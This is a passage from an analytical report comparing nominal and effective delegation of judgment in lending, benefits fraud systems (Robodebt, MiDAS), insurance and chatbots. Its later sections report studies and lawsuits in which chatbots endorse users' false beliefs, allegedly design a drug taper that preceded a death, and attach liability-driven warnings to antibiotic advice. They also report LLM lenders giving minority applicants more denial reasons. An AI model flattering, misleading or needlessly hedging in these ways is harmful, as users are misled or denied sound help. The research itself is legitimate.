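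A second test used about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had routed to lenders almost at random. When an application went to a conventional lender, a Black-owned firm was 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender than a similar firm with an owner of another race, and 5.8 points more likely to get no loan from anyone. Applications sent to fintech lenders showed no racial gap in approvals.

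Automation helped partly by making small loans cheaper to process and by reaching areas with few bank branches. But the effect was larger in places with more anti-Black hostility, measured, for example, by racist Google searches, which suggests that automation also limited discrimination by staff. One author works for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders.

These results are hard to reconcile with any scale that treats more delegation as more dangerous. The banks had automated two early stages of the task, taking in applications and verifying payrolls, and this reduced the harm people caused later, when they chose whom to serve. The results also show a gap in the domain criterion. The AI Act's list covers the credit scores of individuals, so it leaves out most business lending, even though a firm may close without a loan.

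Automation has done less to equalize mortgage prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that guarantee many US mortgages, set their own charges for credit risk, so researchers can compare borrowers whose loans carry the same risk for the lender. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more in interest on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. The gap on home-purchase loans comes to about $240 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

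The working paper also reported that algorithmic lenders discriminated less on price and not at all on approvals. The version published in 2022 narrowed the price claim. Fintech lenders' racial gaps in price were similar to those of other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Software, like a loan officer, can charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around. If minority borrowers have fewer lenders to choose from, they will pay more under such pricing even when nobody handling the loan knows their race.

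### Harm from the model and its data

Some harm arises before anyone decides how much judgment to delegate. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on US mortgages with a traditional statistical model and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. According to a summary of the paper by the research organization FinRegLab, better predictions would probably increase approvals in every group but could also raise average prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

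More accurate predictions can raise some people's costs because they separate borrowers who used to look alike. Suppose a lender estimates that each of ten borrowers has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. A better model puts nine of them at 5 per cent and the tenth at 55 per cent. The average is unchanged, but nine borrowers now qualify for a lower rate and one may get no loan. A racial group gains or loses according to how many of its members the new model moves in each direction, even if the model makes no errors.

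Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants. They traced most of the imprecision to the data, especially thin credit files, rather than to how the model uses them. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals.

An imprecise score can hurt a group even if it is right on average. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay. A precise score might wrongly refuse 8 of the 80 in the first group, while a noisy score wrongly refuses 20 of the 80 in the second. An automatic cut-off would turn those 20 away, and so would an officer who follows the score. An officer who distrusts the score but has only the same sparse credit history could not tell which 20 they are. Reducing delegation would help only if the officer obtained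 new information, such as a record of rent payments.

This harm enters the formula for expected loss mainly through the failure rate, which neither delegation nor domain measures. A human reviewer might even make the harm harder to notice if the lender took the reviewer's signature as proof that the refusals were sound.

The same difficulty arises in new systems that use language models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from five US states. The applicant's finances were identical in both, but one version described a neighbourhood with a large minority population and the other a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Every model had the same task and the same authority to approve or deny applications.

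The racial gap varied greatly between models. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of the minority versions and 34.0 per cent of the white versions. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference, and its largest significant gap anywhere was 2.3 percentage points. Domain and nominal delegation were the same for all four models, so neither could have predicted which would discriminate.

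Instructions to be fair did not reliably help. Agarwal and colleagues told the models to comply with anti-discrimination law, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, or to act as a fair lending examiner, and some of these prompts increased the gaps. When a model denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority one. Even Mistral-7B did this. An applicant with a longer list of reasons has more to fix before reapplying, and a human reviewer might find the refusal more convincing.

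These gaps may be a different size in actual lending. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a lender could leave out, and real lenders had denied all of the applications. The models are also old and much weaker than the best current ones. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that several open models gave minority applicants worse loan recommendations than other applicants with identical finances, but it acknowledges that lenders do not normally let a language model decide alone.

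### When every applicant gets the same error

Defenders of the delegation criterion can reply that a biased loan officer affects only the applicants that officer reviews, while a faulty automated system affects everyone who applies. Full automation may lower the average error rate, but its errors are correlated and fewer people can notice them.

Khoei's study of car loans made between 2018 and 2022 provides a test of this argument before and after the pandemic began. Some of the loans came from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, whose likelihood of using automated underwriting rose noticeably at particular credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score were otherwise similar, so comparing them approximates a randomized experiment. Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting produced similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans became 14.3 percentage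 points more likely to default within three years, relative to loans that people had approved.

That estimate is too large to take literally, since only 2.7 per cent of loans in this sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the thresholds raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8 percentage points, so the statistical method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in measuring it, more than tenfold. The direction is easier to believe, because three-year default rates also rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used human underwriters. The pandemic may have affected the two groups' customers differently, though, which would weaken that comparison.

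Khoei attributes the gap to models that kept applying patterns from before the pandemic. Government relief had temporarily raised many people's credit scores, and human underwriters responded by approving smaller loans for shorter periods. Lenders that used both models and human underwriters moved only about 2.6 per cent of their loans from the models to staff, because trained people were scarce. Fully automated lenders had no human underwriters to turn to. The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders updated their models with newer data.

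A rough calculation combines this result with the earlier car-loan experiment. If automation lowers the default rate by 1.6 percentage points in normal times and raises it by 2.6 points in a crisis, it increases defaults overall only when more than about 38 per cent of loans date from crises. This threshold is only indicative, because the two figures come from very different borrowers. It also ignores timing, and a lender can survive scattered losses more easily than the same losses in one year.

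Shared models raise a similar problem for applicants who try another lender after being refused. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 1 in 1,000 good applicants. If they use the same score and cut-off, all three refuse 1 in 10. On the platform that Costello and colleagues studied, every supplier saw the same score for each customer. Suppliers with the slider adjusted the same customer's credit line by very different amounts, so a customer with an unfairly low score had a better chance of finding a supplier who disagreed with it.

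But people's errors are not always independent either. Black-owned firms sent to a conventional lender in the pandemic program were more likely to end up with no loan from anyone, even though many lenders were making loans. Loan officers at different banks who share a prejudice can all reject the same applicant, much as banks that share a score can.

Full automation may also make wrongful refusals harder to correct. A lender that never makes exceptions to its cut-off never learns how applicants below the cut-off would have repaid, while an officer who occasionally overrides the score produces some evidence. But software is much easier to test for bias. Agarwal and colleagues could submit the same application twice with only the neighbourhood changed, which would be hard with a loan officer who remembers the first file. Once someone finds a fault in a model, one correction applies to every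 later applicant. Lenders have a strong incentive to find faults that cause defaults, but much less reason to look for good applicants they have refused.

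## Case records from benefits, insurance and child welfare

Lenders seldom learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. Government agencies that wrongly accuse people of owing money sometimes do learn of their mistakes, because inquiries, auditors and courts reopen the files. The records of these reviews show who could make a decision, who could contest it, and how one error spread to thousands of cases.

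### Robodebt

Australia calculates many social security benefits from what the recipient earned each fortnight, but its tax office records income by the year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared recipients' reported earnings with their tax records in a scheme that the media named Robodebt. Its software divided a person's annual earnings evenly among 26 fortnights and looked for fortnights in which the person had reported less than that average.

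Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed $13,000.

The department had investigated mismatches with tax data since 1991, and its staff already used averaging. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues describe how the practice changed in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. Compliance officers used to ask the person for payslips and then, if necessary, require the employer to provide payroll records. They could average annual income only after trying every other way to get the real figures. The online system launched in July 2016 dropped the request to employers. It prompted people to enter their old pay data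 themselves and used the average if they didn't.

Officers had carried out about 20,000 investigations a year. The online system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before. The Royal Commission wrote that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The person being assessed was the only one likely to catch an error. Some needed payslips from six years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep, and some who no longer received benefits never got the letter because the department had an old address.

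The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that in about 20 per cent of early cases the department agreed that no debt existed once the person had sent more information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, considered this consistent with the earlier manual process, which made the change look harmless. But the figure includes only errors that recipients managed to disprove, so a false debt based on averaging would not count if the person never replied.

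The Ombudsman also concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. The system kept running until the government's Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. An outside reviewer who relies on the agency for information can therefore miss an error, much as a clerk who sees only a score can.

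In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the Robodebt scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that some recipients went without food and some died by suicide.

### Fraud findings with and without staff in Michigan

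Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect and punish fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it could do this without any human decision. When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate fraud if the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant denied any intent to mislead. The software could not assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

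Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent demands for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and then seized tax refunds. The agency could also take money from wages. Many claimants did not learn of the finding until after the deadline, because the notice had gone to an old address or an online account they no longer checked.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings made by the computer alone and those the computer had referred to an investigator.

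| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered at the time.

The final review compares two degrees of delegation within one agency, programme and period, which is rare. Findings with less delegation were wrong about half as often. That is evidence for the delegation criterion, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and it did not explain in its account of the review how it chose the cases.

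The catch rate could be anywhere within a wide range, because the review covered only findings of fraud and left out everyone whom an investigator had cleared. If the cases sent to investigators were like the rest, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100, and investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds, they must have let about 12 wrong accusations through for 44 per cent of their findings to be wrong. They would have caught the other 73, a catch rate of 86 per cent. But if the computer had sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 per cent were wrong, they could have approved every case, caught no wrong accusations and still produced the same figure.

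There is reason to doubt the higher estimate. The court found that staff applied the same decision rules as the software, and that those rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant failed to respond. In one plaintiff's file, employees' names appear beside almost every step, yet the agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived. In another plaintiff's case, an agency witness attributed the findings to an examiner, but according to the log, the automatic process completed the steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. "Staff involvement" in the agency's records may sometimes mean only that an employee opened the file.

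Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases that involved staff, shows how much a shared rule mattered. Of the 6,872 findings reversed by then, 72 per cent had relied on averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. An investigator who applied this rule correctly would still have made the same errors. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13 per cent of the 14,454 cases reviewed.

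The consulting firm CSG had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with a proposed decision, but not to accept it. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. In hindsight this reluctance was a safeguard, but CSG urged the agency to change the culture behind it.

Appeals corrected few of the errors. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 per cent, ended in an appeal. Even so, FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of all appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Staff warnings eventually led the director to switch off automatic fraud findings that August, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The head of the collections unit testified that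 she had no power to stop collection.

The agency reversed 43,928 findings and promised $20.8 million in refunds, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a state court approved a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024. A federal appeals court had ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because it found that their procedures broke no clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

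### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials delegated less to software and still did serious harm. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits, often demanding the full amount over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parliamentary inquiry called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

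From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The model only selected files, which an official then examined by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why a file had scored highly, so they had nothing specific to check.

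Much of the harm did not depend on the model. The Dutch National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the affair concerned 232 families. Officials had stopped their benefits in an investigation of one childminding agency. Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a family could lose its whole benefit over a small shortfall. The country's highest administrative court upheld this rule until 2019, so a parent who appealed before then could prove the error was minor and still lose. The stakes of the domain and the severity of the rule explain this case better than the degree of judgment delegated to the model.

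### Insurers' doctors

US health insurers generally have a doctor make or approve any refusal based on medical necessity. ProPublica found in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing refusals in batches after software had checked each patient's diagnosis against a list of approved tests. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

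A doctor formally made each of these decisions, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file, so the software effectively decided. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, inexpensive services and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. This reply addresses how severe the harm was, though a patient may still have to pay the bill. It doesn't suggest that the doctors were checking the software's work.

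Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say the insurers used these estimates to stop paying for nursing care too early. In the Humana case, the court's *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) recounts allegations that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's prediction, and refused to show patients the tool's reports. If this is true, employees had the authority to disagree with the tool but risked their jobs if they did. UnitedHealth says the tool guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions.

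The Humana plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals. That figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would produce 2 appeals, and even if both succeeded, nobody would know how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong.

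In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two contract claims proceed. In March a federal judge in California let part of a suit over Cigna's batch refusals proceed, and the Humana order followed in August. These rulings did not determine whether the allegations were true, so the insurers' cases are weaker evidence than the findings on Robodebt or Michigan.

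### Officials who overruled scores

Officials do not always defer to a score. Since 2016, staff on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to end up in foster care, but they decide whether to open an investigation. They investigate the highest-scoring cases by default, and a supervisor must approve any exception. CSG proposed a similar arrangement in Michigan.

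*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines cases from a period when a technical fault fed the model wrong inputs and staff saw some incorrect scores. Staff had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

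The hotline staff had information that the Michigan examiners often lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could read the family's records, so a badly miscalculated score might clash with what they knew. They would have much more trouble noticing a correctly calculated score that overstates the risk in poor families because those families appear more often in public records. The study shows that staff followed the wrong scores less often, but not that they caught most of them.

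A later study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the hotline staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Staff investigated the cases of Black and white children at rates that differed by 9 percentage points. Under the tool alone, the gap would have been 20 points.

Judges' discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky. A 2011 law there required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and made release without cash bail the default for low and moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. In practice, judges therefore delegated less to the score than the law intended. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

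Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who used risk scores for sentencing. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often showed leniency to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk, because they considered young people less blameworthy. Counting these overrides as errors would assume that sentencing aims only to prevent crime.

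Stereotypes can also affect which advice people follow. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested this. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice, which is similar to the result of the experiment with physicians. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

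If that explanation is right, the same officials could catch a different share of the model's errors a few years later. They might also correct the model's errors for one group and accept them for another, and an average override rate would hide that difference.

### Conditions that let errors through

Five conditions recur in the cases that went wrong, although no case depends equally on all of them.

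| Condition | Example | Why errors get through |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse action by default | Michigan found fraud when a claimant did not reply | An error takes effect unless somebody stops it |
| Burden of proof on the person affected | Robodebt recipients had to find old payslips | People without records or help cannot correct the error |
| High volume | Cigna's doctors refused 300,000 claims in two months | Reviewers have no time to read the files |
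| Slow or late appeal | Michigan's appeals backlog passed 26,000 | Money is gone before anyone hears the case |
| Reviewers without independent information | Dutch officials did not know why the model had selected a file | They have nothing to compare with the score |

The first and last conditions largely determine effective delegation, because the first governs what happens when nobody intervenes and the last governs whether someone who intervenes can make an informed decision. A scale of nominal delegation would capture only part of the first condition and none of the last. It would rank the Dutch model well below MiDAS because an official examined every selected file.

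Domain helps to explain why the errors hurt so much. People on benefits have little savings, and a public agency can seize a tax refund without first suing. But Robodebt and the manual checks before it belonged to the same domain, used the same tax data and were run by the same department. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default and the number of cases grew about 39-fold. That growth would have multiplied the total harm even if the error rate had stayed the same, so part of the damage came from how easy automation made it to accuse people.

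A law that applied only to AI could also miss Robodebt and MiDAS, whichever criterion it used. Robodebt relied on division and subtraction, and the federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The AI Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so the Act might cover neither system, even though it lists decisions on public benefits as high-risk.

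### Why failures cannot give rates

Inquiries investigate systems because they have failed, so their reports leave out the systems that worked. Suppose inquiries find failures in nine highly automated benefit systems and one that relies on caseworkers. If agencies run 900 of the first kind and 20 of the second, 1 per cent of the automated systems have failed and 5 per cent of the caseworker systems. Nobody has a count of how many real benefit systems of each kind are in use, and collections of AI incidents lack such a count too.

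Automated failures may also be easier to discover. MiDAS applied the same rules to everyone, so a few successful complaints pointed to thousands of similar errors, and the agency could retrieve the affected files from its database. A caseworker who wrongly accuses ten people a year leaves no comparable record and is unlikely to face a class action. The cases are also skewed toward public agencies, because these answer to auditors, ombudsmen and parliaments, while insurers' internal practices become public mainly through journalists and lawsuits.

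The rates within a single case are more reliable. Michigan's figures of 85 and 44 per cent come from a full count of the unappealed findings, although the agency was judging its own work. They also come from a system that people examined because it was failing. An agency that gave claimants proper notice and did not average their wages could have far lower rates in both rows.

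## User studies and usage records of chatbots and agents

Michigan could reopen its fraud findings because each had left a file, but when someone follows a chatbot's bad advice at home, there is usually no file and no agency has a duty to look for one. The evidence about such advice comes from experiments, court records and chatbot companies' logs. Users nominally delegate little judgment to these tools, since they can ignore the advice, and most of the tools fall outside the AI Act's listed uses. A regulator who relied on the product documentation would therefore rank them as low-risk by either delegation or domain.

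### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and choose a course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they preferred, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

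| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Many left out details the model needed, and some did not choose the right condition even when the model had mentioned it.

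As with the US physicians who used GPT-4, giving the model the whole case would have produced better diagnoses. But a patient at home has no written scenario to give it. The user has to notice the symptoms and decide which ones to mention, and that part of the judgment stays with them however much they trust the answer. Testing the model alone can therefore greatly underestimate how often it fails in use.

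The participants were acting out invented cases, and the three models are now old. A more recent product also judged urgency poorly. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for medical chatbots, cites a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. The service's advice was too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. In 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies it was not urgent enough, which is the same kind of error as in the chest pain example, where nobody is there to catch it.

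A chatbot can also change decisions that a doctor formally makes. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a month-long field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a public hospital in China. They offered a chatbot to a random half of certain physicians' patients before the appointment. This chatbot advised only the patient, whereas PreA wrote a report for the specialist. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time, but attached warnings to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics. Chen and colleagues attribute this caution to developers' fear of liability, since a wrong drug could lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing.

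The physicians' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87 per cent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on users are 27 and 16 points. The changes occurred mainly among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input.

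The chatbot had no formal role in these prescriptions. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but the researchers could not establish which. Patients with access to the chatbot also reported being less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. A doctor's appointment is a weaker check on a chatbot if the patient arrives with its recommendations and the doctor goes along with them.

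### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have the training to check a chatbot's research, and citations are among the easiest parts to check. Even so, in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began tracking such decisions in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

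Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere accusations and invented citations that nobody noticed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They often can't get a lawyer, so the chatbot may be doing all the legal research for someone who doesn't know where to look up a case.

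The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and 117 had been logged in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote. At that pace the quarter would end at about 200, although courts may still issue decisions about earlier filings. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one. If he is right, the failure rate fell while delegation probably grew. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates reported using AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

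Nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI, so these counts don't give an error rate. They also reflect the errors that are easiest to catch. A judge or opponent who looks up an invented case will find nothing, but an argument that subtly weakens the client's position may go unnoticed. Hicks lists both among AI's legal mistakes, but only the invented case is likely to be recorded in a database.

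The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers tools that help judges research the law but not those that lawyers and litigants use for the same purpose. This makes some sense, because a judge's error binds the parties, while a judge can still catch a litigant's error. But someone who loses their home because their defence relied on invented cases is harmed about as much as someone who loses it through a judge's error.

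### Lawsuits over chatbot conversations

Lawsuits against chatbot makers involve much higher stakes, though their central claims remain allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes suits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT's discussions of dark philosophical ideas led his 15-year-old son to take his own life.

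Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October 2026, the same week that private plaintiffs filed five complaints. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle suits brought by several families, which leaves open whether the conversations caused the harm.

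One case closely resembles the chest pain example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for coming off the drug that controlled her seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. No court has ruled on the claim that this contributed to her death.

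If the allegation is true, the model chose the treatment and the doses, and the patient only had to carry out the plan. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this would still rate level 3 or 4, the same as a film suggestion from a chatbot. The scale accounts for her freedom to refuse the advice but not for whether she had any means of judging it.

The lawsuits can't show how often chatbots hurt people. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, but the court files contain only the conversations that preceded a tragedy. The files also can't show what the same people would have done without a chatbot, which will probably be the hardest question for the courts.

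### Conversations in which users hand over judgment

Company logs include ordinary conversations as well as disastrous ones, so researchers can use them to calculate how often the disastrous ones occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for three kinds of exchange. In the first, the model may distort the user's view of the facts, for example by confirming that the user is the target of a conspiracy. In the second, the user asks the model to judge what is right or who is to blame. In the third, the user lets the model make personal decisions or write messages that the user then sends.

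A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

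Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of facts, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The model more often endorsed what users already believed than invented false information. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis. The three kinds of exchange were more common among these users.

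The rates differed greatly by topic. The table counts conversations with at least a moderate rating on any of the three kinds.

| Topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

The topic of a conversation predicts how likely users are to hand over judgment, which looks like good evidence for sorting by domain. But the topic with the highest rate is not among the AI Act's eight areas, and no list of uses includes decisions such as whether to leave a partner.

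The rate for software is low partly because Sharma and colleagues count an action only if it involves the user's values. They rate help with technical tasks as "none", so a programmer who lets the model write an entire application would not count. The figures therefore measure how often people delegate personal judgments, and are weak evidence of how much judgment they delegate overall.

A user can also hand over a judgment without suffering harm. The researchers call most of what they found "potential", because transcripts rarely show what the user did next. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and often acted on them. They found signs in 0.018 per cent that users had acted on the model's advice against their own values. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the model and immediately regretted it. The true rates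 are probably higher, because users who later regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for any of the three kinds received positive ratings more often than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had accepted a moral judgment or acted on advice that went against their own values. The researchers often identified those cases from the user's expressions of regret.

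A developer who relied on ratings to detect harm would therefore notice the judgments and messages that users regretted but miss the false beliefs. Training on ratings could make the problem worse, though the evidence is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

### Advice that users cannot check

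How much judgment a user in effect delegates to an advisory tool depends on how well they can recognize and reject a wrong answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis, points out that lay people have no training in weighing possible diagnoses against each other or in judging how reliable an answer is for their own case. They have few independent grounds for rejecting a recommendation, so being formally free to reject it helps them little.

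People tend to follow chatbots' advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, after being warned to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of this group reported following the advice. In a control group that talked only about hobbies, 59.5 per cent reported following some suggestion, so part of the 75.6 per cent may reflect a readiness to answer yes to such a question.

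Higher stakes made little difference to whether people followed advice. They followed it in more than 60 per cent of cases where the stakes were high or very high. Topic made some difference, with 73.0 per cent following advice on health and 64.8 per cent following advice on careers. If this pattern holds for wrong advice, domain has only a modest effect on whether people act on the advice, and it affects harm mainly by changing how severe the harm is.

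The trial could not test what happens when the advice is wrong, because the researchers screened every reply and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them. Only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice. The 75.6 per cent figure therefore measures agreement rather than effective delegation. The advice also did participants little lasting good, since their well-being ended up no better than that of the people who had chatted about hobbies.

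Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested wrong advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave participants 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability. Students in an earlier test had got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

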